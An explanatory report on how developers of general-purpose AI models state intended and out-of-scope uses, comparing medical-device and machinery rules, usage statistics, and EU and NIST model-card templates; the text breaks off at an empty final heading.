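# Stating intended use and out-of-scope use for general-purpose AI models

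## What a statement of intended use is and why general-purpose models make it hard to write

A statement of intended use briefly says what a product is for, who should use it and under what conditions. Makers of medical devices and machinery have to write one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models write them too, usually as part of a model card, a short public document that describes a model and its uses, test results and limits. Researchers proposed the model card format in 2019. Under the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), for example, the developer names the model's main purposes, its intended users and their level of expertise, and the applications it does not suit. The developer also states whether the model serves a specific task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, or is general-purpose.

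The first difficulty is that a developer is allowed to enter "general-purpose tool" as the intended use, which fills in the field without naming a use.

### The basic terms

A letting agency that wants software to answer tenants' questions about repairs might buy a chat assistant from a software firm that built it on a large AI developer's language model.

The language model is a *general-purpose AI model* because it performs many distinct tasks competently and other companies can build it into many different products. The same model that explains how to bleed a radiator can also write code or summarise a court ruling. An *AI system* is a model together with the interface, tools, filters and instructions that make it usable. Here, the system is the chat assistant, including its chat window, its standing instruction to keep to repairs and its link to the plumber's calendar. A *deployment*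 is a particular system in use by particular people, in a particular setting, for particular tasks. Here, the agency's tenants use the assistant for help with repairs such as leaking taps.

A *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses a system in its own work. The AI developer is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider, and the letting agency is the deployer.

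The *intended use* is what the provider says the model or system is for, including who will use it and under what conditions. EU law calls this the "intended purpose". The software firm might write that its product answers tenants' questions about minor repairs in rented flats, with a member of staff confirming every booking. An *out-of-scope use* is one the provider says the product is not for, whatever the reason. Advice on fighting an eviction could be out of scope only because the firm never checked those answers. A *prohibited use* is an out-of-scope use that the provider forbids by contract, licence or policy, such as sorting would-be tenants by ethnic origin. Providers usually set out these bans in an *acceptable use policy*, a list of permitted and forbidden uses tied to the terms of service or a licence.

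*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended use that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour. A tenant who smells gas and messages the assistant instead of ringing the emergency line means no harm, but the firm should have anticipated this use.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The firm might argue that its assistant is safe enough for repair questions and cite tests in which it gave the emergency number whenever a user mentioned gas. An *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. For a driverless shuttle, the domain might be one loop around a campus, in daylight, below 25 kilometres an hour.

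### What the statement does for a machine or a medical device

For a conventional product, the manufacturer states the intended use early, and much of the safety work depends on it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, decides whether the risk needs reducing, and reduces it if so. The *Essential health and safety requirements* of the older Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces, also put the limits before the hazards. For a saw meant for dry timber, the manufacturer analyses kickback, dust, and what happens if a carpenter removes the guard to save time. The analysis doesn't cover cutting frozen meat unless butchers can be expected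 to buy the saw.

A manufacturer has to do more about a misuse than warn against it in the instructions. It must first design hazards out where possible, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any risk that remains.

The statement also determines which tests count. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) calls it a "boundary condition" on the requirements a device must meet. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) divides it into four elements: what the device does, which patients it covers, who operates it and in what environment. In the guidance's worked example, a manufacturer of software that looks for diabetic eye disease first writes that it covers "patients with diabetes". But the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, so the draft includes patients for whom no one has shown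 that the software works. A trial can check every phrase of the rewritten version, which names trained optometrists as the users, early-stage disease as the target, adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes as the population, and particular scanners and operating systems as the environment. The rewritten version also sets minimums of 97% for sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes the software catches) and 88% for specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears).

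If a manufacturer leaves the patient population open, the regulator assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence to match. In another of the agency's examples, software is meant to help general practitioners spot gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The test data came from specialist radiographers at a single centre, using one type of ultrasound machine on patients who were mostly women and none younger than 43. The manufacturer has to narrow the age range, run a new study with general practitioners and wait two years for authorisation. MHRA's rule of thumb is that a statement is probably wrong if no one can assemble the clinical evidence or run a trial to show that the device works as stated.

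Under US device regulation, responsibility for use outside the statement falls on whoever gives the product its new use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) ties a device's intended uses to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes claims, advertising, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. A firm does not intend a new use merely because it knows doctors use its authorised device that way. A distributor who sells the device for a different purpose must supply labelling for that purpose.

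### Why a general-purpose model has no such statement to give

Someone who builds a plant-recognition model knows roughly what to write in a statement of intended use. The task is naming a species, the input is a photograph of a plant, and the error is a wrong name. The developer can set aside a few thousand labelled photographs, count how many the model names correctly, and report where it does badly. A wrong name can cause harm in only a few ways, such as a forager mistaking hemlock for cow parsley, so the developer can think them through and warn against using the model to decide what to eat.

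A general-purpose model has no fixed kind of input or output. The input may be a photograph, a tenancy contract or a large body of code, and the output may be a diagnosis or a bedtime story. No single definition of error covers all these uses.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why general-purpose models are harder to test than task-specific systems. An evaluator of a task-specific system knows what to test, can limit the range of inputs, and can expect another evaluator to reproduce the result. An evaluator of a general-purpose model instead measures broad capabilities, such as reasoning or language understanding, with benchmark questions that often have little connection to any real job. Companies that build on the model then adjust it through further training or instructions, after which it may behave quite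 differently.

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that general-purpose models have too many different uses for one set of rules to address the risks of each. Systems that screen job applicants, loan applicants or tenants differ in detail, but all of them help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, and legislators can write one set of rules for all of them. General-purpose models can make those decisions too, but they can also write children's stories with unsuitable material, draft legal documents that invent facts or reveal clients' secrets, and produce code with security holes. A rule covering all these uses has to leave out the particulars that made each one worrying. What the uses still have in common is mostly technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy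 to measure but reveal little about harm. A threshold on computing power can miss a misinformation bot trained with very little of it and catch a climate model trained with a lot. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

The argument is about legislation, but it also applies to a provider drafting a statement of intended use. A provider cannot tell which hazards to analyse or which tests to run from wording that is true of every use, such as "generating and analysing text".

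It goes a little too far, because general-purpose models share some failings as well as technical properties. The same paper describes their tendency to make up plausible falsehoods, which appears in legal drafts and medical notes alike. A provider can test for this without knowing the use, but how much it matters depends on the use. An invented precedent in a court filing is a serious matter, whereas fiction calls for invention.

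The problem is not entirely new. In 2023 the MHRA warned about hospital software that bundles separate modules, such as one predicting sepsis and another predicting cardiac arrest, into a single product for triage. Each module has a clear purpose, but the product as a whole has none that a trial could assess, and the manufacturer needs evidence for every module. A general-purpose model resembles such a product, but without a fixed list of modules.

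### The reply that products have purposes even if models do not

Almost everyone uses general-purpose models through products, many of which have a specific purpose. TORTUS, a British product built on a language model, transcribes a patient's consultation, picks out the clinically relevant parts and arranges them into notes and letters. One could state its intended use about as precisely as the eye scanner's. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend that regulators focus on applications and their consequences, and reserve technical thresholds for narrow cases, such as help with biological weapons, where the harm may be too severe to wait until it happens.

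The reply resolves much of the difficulty for a product like TORTUS, but some remains because the product still contains a general-purpose model. TORTUS was one of two case studies at a February 2026 workshop of regulators, clinicians and companies. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the participants' findings, which are not agency policy. The central problem for TORTUS was to define where note-taking becomes help with diagnosis, which would probably move the product into a stricter regulatory class. A conventional device seldom crosses such a line by itself, but a language model does not always produce the output its manufacturer intended, especially without guardrails.

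Participants therefore thought disclaimers were not enough and wanted technical limits, such as restricting responses to predefined uses or turning off diagnostic output in tools not meant for clinical work. They also noted that tight limits may put users off, and that a patient who can't get an answer from the regulated product can ask the same question of a general-purpose assistant that has no such limits.

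The reply does not cover that assistant, which is a product but has a purpose hardly narrower than the model's. It also leaves the model's provider with nothing definite to write, since the purpose appears only in someone else's product. Wang and colleagues note that the developer of a task-specific system often works alongside the customer and knows the final use, while many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. They do not think this excuses the model's provider, who keeps control over the core components and has great market power over everyone downstream.

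### Model or system: what the statement describes

A statement of intended use may describe a model or a system, and it is not always clear which. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from academic papers, standards and laws and finds the boundary between the two persistently blurred. It proposes a working test for present-day neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

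Under this test, a small trained add-on that adapts a model to a new job is part of the model. The standing instructions that a company places before every conversation are part of the system, as is a database that the product uses to look up facts. Safety filters are also part of the system, even when the provider sells them in one package with the model. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

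The distinction between a model and a system matters because people use models through systems. The statement "does not give medical advice" may be true of a chat assistant with a filter but false when another company uses the same model without the filter. A reader who thinks the statement describes the model will expect a limit that the model does not have.

Providers' own labels do not settle where a model ends. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. They also note that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. They favour having each provider state in writing where it considers its model to end.

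The boundary also affects who is held responsible for harm. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model and that their app only gave users access to it. The court focused instead on the developers' changes to the system's instructions, safety settings and interaction design. The developers have appealed. Any statement of intended use from the model's provider would have described the model as it was before the developers built it into a different product. Further training can also change the model itself, and even a small amount may undo its safety training.

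### What a claim of safety needs

Safety engineers have long held that calling a system safe means nothing until someone says what it is for and where it will run. The definition of *safety case* in the British standards body BSI's automated-driving vocabulary (2023) ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote a UK Ministry of Defence definition that does the same. Kelly (2003) wrote in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that "context-free safety is impossible to argue", and invited the reader to try arguing for the safety of a house brick. In a safety case, context defines what a claim is about, while an assumption is something the argument needs but does not prove.

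For the eye scanner, the statement of intended use supplies the context, and the manufacturer can test the device with the patients and equipment listed in it. The statement also depends on optometrists scanning only those patients, which is easy to believe because the device does only one thing. With a general-purpose model, the context is hard to write down, and it is hard to believe that users will keep to it. What would have to be true for a statement of intended use to support a claim that such a model is safe?

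## Listing the uses a model is meant for, is put to and could be put to

To write a statement of intended use, a provider first lists the uses it plans and advertises, the uses people make of the model in practice, and the uses that are foreseeable from what the model can do. The provider cannot test the model for a use that nobody has written down, and a use that appears in practice but not in the plans has probably not been tested.

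### Where the three lists come from

The planned uses are the easiest to collect because they appear in product plans, sales pages, customer instructions and documentation examples. Marketing counts too, because the EU's AI Act takes a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's promotional material. A slogan such as "ask it anything" may weaken a careful statement of intended use elsewhere. This list leaves out uses that customers come up with themselves.

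The observed uses come from conversation logs and surveys, neither of which covers uses that nobody has tried yet. Logs record people's requests, but seldom why they made them or what they did with the answers. Researchers can ask about both in a survey. For example, Yam (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that some people use chatbots to make their own diagnoses. In a log, the same people might seem to be asking about a symptom, such as a rash, only out of curiosity.

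To list foreseeable uses, the provider starts from tests of the model's capabilities and asks who would want each ability, and for what. For paid work, economists already have a measure called *theoretical exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in theory do. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) compares this with *observed exposure*, the share of tasks for which people already use Claude. Tasks that a model could in theory do but for which people don't yet use Claude are candidates for the foreseeable list. Survey respondents also said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested, although the survey reached heavy users more than light ones.

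Measures based on occupations miss what people do outside paid work, such as seeking comfort or planning a fraud. A list of uses is also hard to finish, because a model that writes well can write almost anything. EU law narrows the task somewhat by including only misuse that is reasonably foreseeable.

### What people do with general-purpose assistants

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of OpenAI's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated pipeline sorted a representative sample of conversations into 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into broader topics. They also classified intent as a request for information or advice, a request to produce something, or self-expression. Three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made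 up nearly 80% of conversations.

OpenAI publishes newer figures in a series called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 data, practical advice was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help had fallen to 4.6%. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) puts the share of requests for work at 32.2%, down from 51.6%. A provider that wrote its statement around office work when that made up half of requests would now be describing less than a third of them.

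About one in five ChatGPT messages sought information. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, noted that this share had grown less than OpenAI's earlier data indicated. Both sets of figures describe the same company's product, so small changes between editions deserve little weight. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) divides work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, such as preparing instructional materials or analysing business data. These categories are specific enough for someone to begin designing a test.

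Anthropic's June report sorts conversations by what the user takes away from them. Its classifier recognizes more than 30 kinds of output and found one in 93% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The kind of output is a weak indicator of its purpose, since 42% of translations were for work and 44% were personal. Overall, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical and investment questions and made more requests for emotional support.

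The sampling period also matters. For the March edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week, 5 to 12 February. The trade site PPC Land reports that the sample contained a million conversations. Daily sampling for the June edition showed that tax questions on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, were at eight times their average level in May. The February sample could not have shown this peak, whatever its size.

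Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides an independent dataset. From July 2025 to June 2026, 73,852 volunteers in the United States gave researchers access to their ChatGPT conversations. A language model assigned each of 3.4 million conversations a main subject from a list of 28, using only the person's messages. Health was the most common, at 10.2%. When a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. And 49% of the people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. A provider could therefore accurately describe health as about a tenth of its traffic or as a subject raised by about half its users, even if it had never checked its health answers.

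### What the usage figures hide

To protect privacy, OpenAI and Anthropic use software to classify the conversations, then publish totals. Totals don't show the differences within a category. "Medical questions" may include both a parent asking what a fever means and a diabetic adjusting an insulin dose. Small groups can disappear altogether, as when Anthropic's June report merges occupations with few respondents, and a dangerous use may well be a small group. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they cannot check how often the classifier was wrong.

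Much business use is missing too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), Signals measures only individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), so it leaves out company subscriptions and the products that other firms build on OpenAI's models. If the letting agency's repair assistant ran on one of those models, the data would not include the agency's tenants. The data probably understate coding for the same reason.

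Anthropic's figures include its API, which lets other firms' software use the model. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this traffic as mostly business use. But the Index counts only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it misses customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service.

Researchers who want to read conversations can use public collections, but these skew towards casual use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses one of these, WildChat, whose makers gave people free access to chatbots in exchange for their transcripts. The released version of WildChat omits conversations flagged as toxic, so it is a poor source for finding excluded uses.

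Independent studies also tend to reuse the companies' categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, covers donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It uses OpenAI's 24 categories to allow a direct comparison, and adds a method that finds topics without a fixed list.

### Describing one use at a time

Nobody can test "practical advice, 28.1%". Someone has to break it into single uses and describe each of them.

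*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) provides a form for describing an AI system's use. The form is based on the tables and diagrams that software engineers have long used to plan programs, with added fields from drafts of the AI Act. The diagram shows the system's boundary, the people and other systems outside it, and what each does with the system. The table describes the use in words, with a suggested limit of 100 words each for the context and the scope.

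The format's worked example is a phone app that describes the surroundings to someone with a visual impairment. Most of the app counts as social assistance, but it also recognises the faces of friends and relatives, which puts it under remote biometric identification, a high-risk area in the draft Act. A provider that wanted the app to count as low-risk would have to remove face recognition. Eleven scientists who contribute to EU digital policy tried out the format, so there is little evidence yet of how well an ordinary product team could use it.

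Here is a card for the letting agency's assistant, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Report a repair and arrange a visit |
| Context of use | Tenants of one agency write in English through its website. A member of staff confirms every booking. |
| Scope | Identify a minor fault, suggest simple steps and propose an appointment |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | None claimed |
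| Type of product | Software application |
| Safety component? | No |
| Application area | Housing |
| Primary actor | Tenant |
| Stakeholders and interests | Agency staff (fewer calls), landlord (cost), plumber (accurate job details), neighbours (leaks and gas) |
| Main course | The tenant describes the fault, the assistant asks questions and gives advice, the tenant picks a time, and staff confirm it. |
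| Extensions | If the tenant mentions gas, the assistant gives the emergency number and stops troubleshooting. If the fault is unclear, it passes the conversation to staff. |
| Open issues, including foreseeable misuse | Tenants may write here instead of ringing the emergency line, ask about eviction, or attempt repairs beyond their skill. |

The entry on safety components is the least certain. "No" is reasonable as long as the agency keeps other ways to report an emergency and tenants know about them. The answer would have to change, even with the same software, if the agency closed its phone line and let the assistant decide which reports were urgent, because a mistake could then endanger people.

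*AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead divides what AI systems do into 16 activities, including content creation, detection, prediction and recommendation. These activities apply in any sector and with any technique, and a task involves one or more of them. The repair assistant's work involves digital assistance, information retrieval and recommendation, plus some process automation for the bookings.

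The taxonomy is useful because a good way of measuring recommendations in a shop may also work for repairs. Theofanos and colleagues leave to future research how to combine the results for several activities into one measure. The taxonomy also works better for a single task than for a general-purpose assistant, which would fit nearly every category that doesn't require a robot or a vehicle.

Microsoft (2022) has released the impact assessment template it developed for its own AI systems. In it, Microsoft asks teams to state separately where the system is deployed now, where the upcoming release will go and where the system might go later, and to do the same for languages. The language question is worth asking early for the repair assistant, because some tenants will write in Polish or Urdu even if the firm hasn't planned for those languages.

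Microsoft's guide to its template covers the complexity of the task and the setting, the role of humans, and restricted and unsupported uses. The company's Responsible AI Standard requires its teams to update the impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 also covers AI impact assessment.

A provider that lists hundreds of uses will want software to organize the descriptions. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes a format with one version for people and another for machines.

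### Task, sector, user or consequence

A list of uses needs a rule for where one use ends and the next begins. If a model summarises hospital discharge letters, its provider could list the use by task (summarising) or by sector (healthcare). A provider can test summarising on many letters at once, and a classifier can recognise it in a log. Listing the use as healthcare helps in finding the rules that apply, but healthcare also includes very different uses, such as drawing up the cleaners' rota.

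Summarizing a medical letter counts as two uses if we classify uses by user, because a doctor who has the original letter may notice that the summary omits a drug, while a patient probably won't. If we classify uses by the consequence of an error, it belongs with other uses in which a missing line can injure someone. Classification by consequence is the most relevant to safety and the hardest to draw from data, because logs don't record what happened afterwards.

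Counting conversations shows how often people put a model to each use, but not how much each use matters to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* covers a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked other activities, such as coming up with ideas, as more important to research results.

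Subject labels can also mislead. In the Rutgers data, 53% of conversations about politics, government or law concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large. A provider that listed "politics" and prepared only for arguments about elections would have missed more than half of these conversations.

The list is best organised by task, since both testers and classifiers can work with tasks. Each entry should also name the user and the likely consequence of an error. The provider should split an entry when either of these differs enough to require another test. For example, summarising a discharge letter for a doctor and summarising it for a patient would be separate entries.

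### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, the provider of a general-purpose assistant has listed the assistant's intended uses and excluded others, including diagnosing illness. The provider then draws 1,000 conversations at random. Of these, 620 fall under listed uses, 300 under uses that the provider permits but has not listed, and 80 under excluded uses.

In the sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% fall under excluded uses. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000), or about 6.3% to 9.7%. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, about 80,000 fall under excluded uses, with an interval of roughly 63,000 to 97,000. At that volume, the exclusion is a poor description of how people use the assistant.

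The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample and assumes that every label is correct. Suppose software sorted the conversations, catching 90% of the excluded ones but also flagging 3% of the rest by mistake. If the true excluded share is *t*, the software flags 0.9*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*) of all conversations. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives a *t* of about 5.7%, which is below the bottom of the interval.

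Rare uses are harder to detect. If a use never appears in the 1,000 conversations, its true share could still be as high as 0.3% at the same level of confidence, which is 3,000 conversations a day. The most serious misuses are probably this rare or rarer, so a provider has to take them from its list of foreseeable uses and search for them specifically.

The 300 permitted but unlisted conversations are easier to deal with. The provider can look for uses that recur, write entries for them and test the model on them. It could also add "general assistance" to the list, which would raise the listed share from 62% to 92% without any new tests.

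### Signs of a poor list

"General assistance" is so wide a category that it includes every permitted use. "Practical guidance" is nearly as wide. It is a reasonable heading for a study of a billion people's habits, but on a provider's list it would cover both bleeding a radiator and changing a dose of insulin. A quick way to check a list is to ask its writer for a permitted use that is not on it. If they can't think of one, the categories are too wide.

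A large "other" group, such as the 300 conversations in the example, is the opposite sign. A small one is less reassuring than it looks, because its size depends on the classifier's instructions. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Microsoft's researchers instructed their classifier to answer "unclear" only when a conversation was uninterpretable or could belong anywhere, such as a bare "hello".

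That rule suits a study of broad patterns. A provider that copied it would assign unusual conversations to the nearest listed use, which would make it look as if someone had tested for them. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of public conversations with five chatbots, keeps "Other/Unknown" as one of its seven topics. A provider should also keep such a category and read the conversations in it, because unforeseen uses are most likely to appear there.

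## Writing the intended-use part of a model card

After listing a model's uses, a provider has to describe them for readers outside the company, usually in a model card. Three templates set out what to write: the original model card proposal, a form attached to an EU code of practice, and a draft that the US agency NIST published in July 2026. A provider can complete any of them without naming a use that someone could test.

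### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model they release. Its template has nine sections, and the intended-use section has three entries.

Under "primary intended uses", the developer states whether the model is for general or specific tasks, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. Under "primary intended users", they might name hobbyists or businesses, which gives readers some idea of the range of inputs the model can handle. The third entry lists out-of-scope uses and is inspired by warning labels on food and toys.

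Intended uses may be "as broadly or narrowly defined as the developers intend". For example, a developer who built a model simply to label images can list labeling images as its intended use.

This freedom did little harm in the two finished cards from Mitchell and colleagues, which describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each model takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a tester can start even from a description as vague as "labels images."

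However, the rest of the card depends on the statement of use. A main aim of the format was to report results separately for different groups of people, because commercial face recognition had turned out to work worse for darker-skinned women. The developer chooses the groups based on the intended use and the setting. If the intended use is "general-purpose tool", the developer has no sensible way to choose. Skin tone matters when a model is used to examine a photograph of a rash, but how well the reader knows English probably matters more when the model is used to explain a tenancy contract.

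### The EU form: intended uses or restricted uses

The EU's Model Documentation Form is specifically for general-purpose models. It comes from the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which providers can sign to help show that they meet the AI Act's documentation duties. A signatory commits to recording all the information listed in the form by the time it puts a model on the EU market. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

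Under "Intended uses", the provider describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, beyond those already illegal. The recommended length is 200 words. Either description has to follow the provider's instructions for use, terms and conditions, sales material and technical documentation. If neither description is compatible with the model's licence, the provider may enter "N/A". That option presumably exists for open licences that let anyone use a model for anything.

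Letting providers choose between the two descriptions weakens the field considerably. A provider can complete the field by listing only forbidden uses, such as writing malware, which leaves every other use neither intended nor excluded. A software firm choosing a model for the letting agency's repair assistant would learn only that the provider doesn't forbid advice on repairs. A provider that lists intended uses can also be vague, since the form's own examples include a "variety of natural language tasks" alongside translation and scheduling.

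A separate field covers the types of AI system that other companies can build the model into. The provider again chooses whether to describe systems that suit the model or systems that should not contain it, in up to 300 words. The examples include conversational assistants, decision support, autonomous systems and surveillance. For a general-purpose model, this may be the more useful field, because a provider usually knows more about the kinds of product its customers build than about what people do with them. The provider could write, for instance, that the model suits assistants whose users decide what to do next but not systems that control machinery without a person's approval, and a firm can tell which of these it is building.

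A third field holds a link to the acceptable use policy, or a note that none exists.

The provider gives all this to companies that build on the model, and to the EU's AI Office or national authorities if the AI Office requests it. The Code only encourages publication, so the public may never see the statement. These companies can also ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. The firm behind the repair assistant could ask whether anyone had tested the model on messages about gas leaks.

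Signatories update the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release a new version of the model. They keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, so a provider that rewrites its statement in the ninth year can delete the earlier wording a year later. For most of the decade, though, an investigator could find out what the provider had declared at the time of an accident.

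### NIST's draft: seven fields, mostly optional

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is what NIST calls a zero draft, and its template is not yet a standard. NIST prepares a zero draft with public comments and then hands it to a standards committee. It took comments on this one until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Use of the document is voluntary, so a provider must include the "required" items only if it wants to claim that it conforms.

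Clause 5.3 contains the basic template for models. It requires only the field that identifies the model, so "Intended Use" is optional. A provider that fills it in may list the applications the model suits or is known not to suit, its tasks and domains, the functions it offers, and the types of system that can contain it. If the card includes any of this information, the "Intended Use" field must contain it or a reference to it, so readers know where to look.

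Licence terms and bans have their own field. This improves on the EU form, where a provider can answer a question about the model's intended use by listing prohibited uses.

Annex A.3 contains a more detailed version for general use. It raises intended use from optional to recommended and divides it into seven parts:

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Intended task | Applications or use cases, such as translation | Recommended if the model has defined tasks, otherwise optional |
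| 2.2 Applicable domains | Sectors for which the developer designed the model | Optional |
| 2.3 Intended stakeholders | Main people and organisations that may benefit from the model or feel its effects | Optional |
| 2.4 Deploying entities | Who deploys the model | Optional |
| 2.5 Limitations | Technical constraints and known failures | Recommended if the provider knows of likely uses for which the model is ill suited |
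| 2.6 Anticipated use | How the provider expects people to use the model for the intended tasks | Optional |
| 2.7 Out-of-scope use | Notable uses for which the model is unsuitable or inadvisable | Optional |

The developer of a plant-recognition model should name its task in field 2.1, but the provider of a model without defined tasks can leave the field blank, even though such models most need a statement of intended use. A card with no intended-use section at all can still conform, because NIST treats recommendations as advice. The template also has no separate field for users. Field 2.3 groups them with everyone else the model affects, so an entry could list doctors and patients without indicating which of them should use the model.

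The fields for test results are more promising. A provider that documents its evaluations separately for more than one task or application must state which intended use each group of results concerns. Readers could then see which intended uses have no tests. However, a provider could avoid this rule by reporting all its benchmark scores in a single pooled table. Another optional field, for reports after release, lets providers list the model's major use cases, so readers could compare observed uses with planned ones.

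Amironesei and Dunietz define a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters. The template therefore leaves out a filter that checks answers before the user sees them, even if the provider always supplies the filter with the model. They chose this narrow scope because methods for documenting whole systems are less mature, with too little literature to base a standard on, and because they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. They invite reviewers to suggest one.

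The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, had already criticised this limit in an earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025). It argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact (CADE summarises the comments in *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). The group pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to acknowledge that such documentation is important and commit to it as future work. The 2026 draft leaves it to future work but gives no date. BSA (2025), a software trade association, raised other concerns, asking for tiers of documentation and protection for proprietary information.

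For a statement of intended use, the Center's position is stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Under NIST's definition they are one model, so a single intended-use entry would have to cover both, even though their users and permitted tasks differ.

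### What current cards offer instead

A developer can describe a model's purpose by listing tasks or capabilities or by referring to a policy, or it can omit the purpose. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists capabilities and refers to a policy. Its table of contents has no section on intended use, though the card is more than 200 pages long. The summary introduces the model through its advances in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. A short section near the front refers readers to the company's Usage Policy for prohibited uses and the requirements on high-risk ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also opens with capabilities, describing gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks.

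Describing what a model can do doesn't tell readers what its developer intends it to be used for. A law firm that reads that the model is better at knowledge work learns that it may be worth trying, but not whether Anthropic intends lawyers to rely on it. The September card includes results for particular jobs, including legal tasks, office documents and two health benchmarks. Without an intended-use section, readers have to guess why Anthropic included them. Anthropic may have tested health answers because it wants people to ask health questions, or because people ask them anyway.

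The clearest statement of purpose in the card's introduction is about Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic could state both the task and the human check in one sentence because the product does one thing. It adds that the product is for its enterprise customers.

Anthropic says briefly that Claude typically replies in the user's language and that quality varies by language. The card also reports multilingual benchmarks, from which a careful reader might infer which languages are safe to use.

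The policy states some of the missing conditions. For high-risk uses, Anthropic requires safeguards such as human oversight and telling people they are dealing with AI. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, these requirements apply only where the model's output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also describes programmes that let users apply for adjusted safeguards in some high-risk fields.

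It makes sense to keep bans in a policy, since most should be the same across a company's models. But a policy is a poor substitute for a list of uses, because it can permit things that a particular model does badly. Policies also change. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", so someone who reads the September card two years later will need to find the September 2026 version of the policy.

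### How well developers fill in their cards

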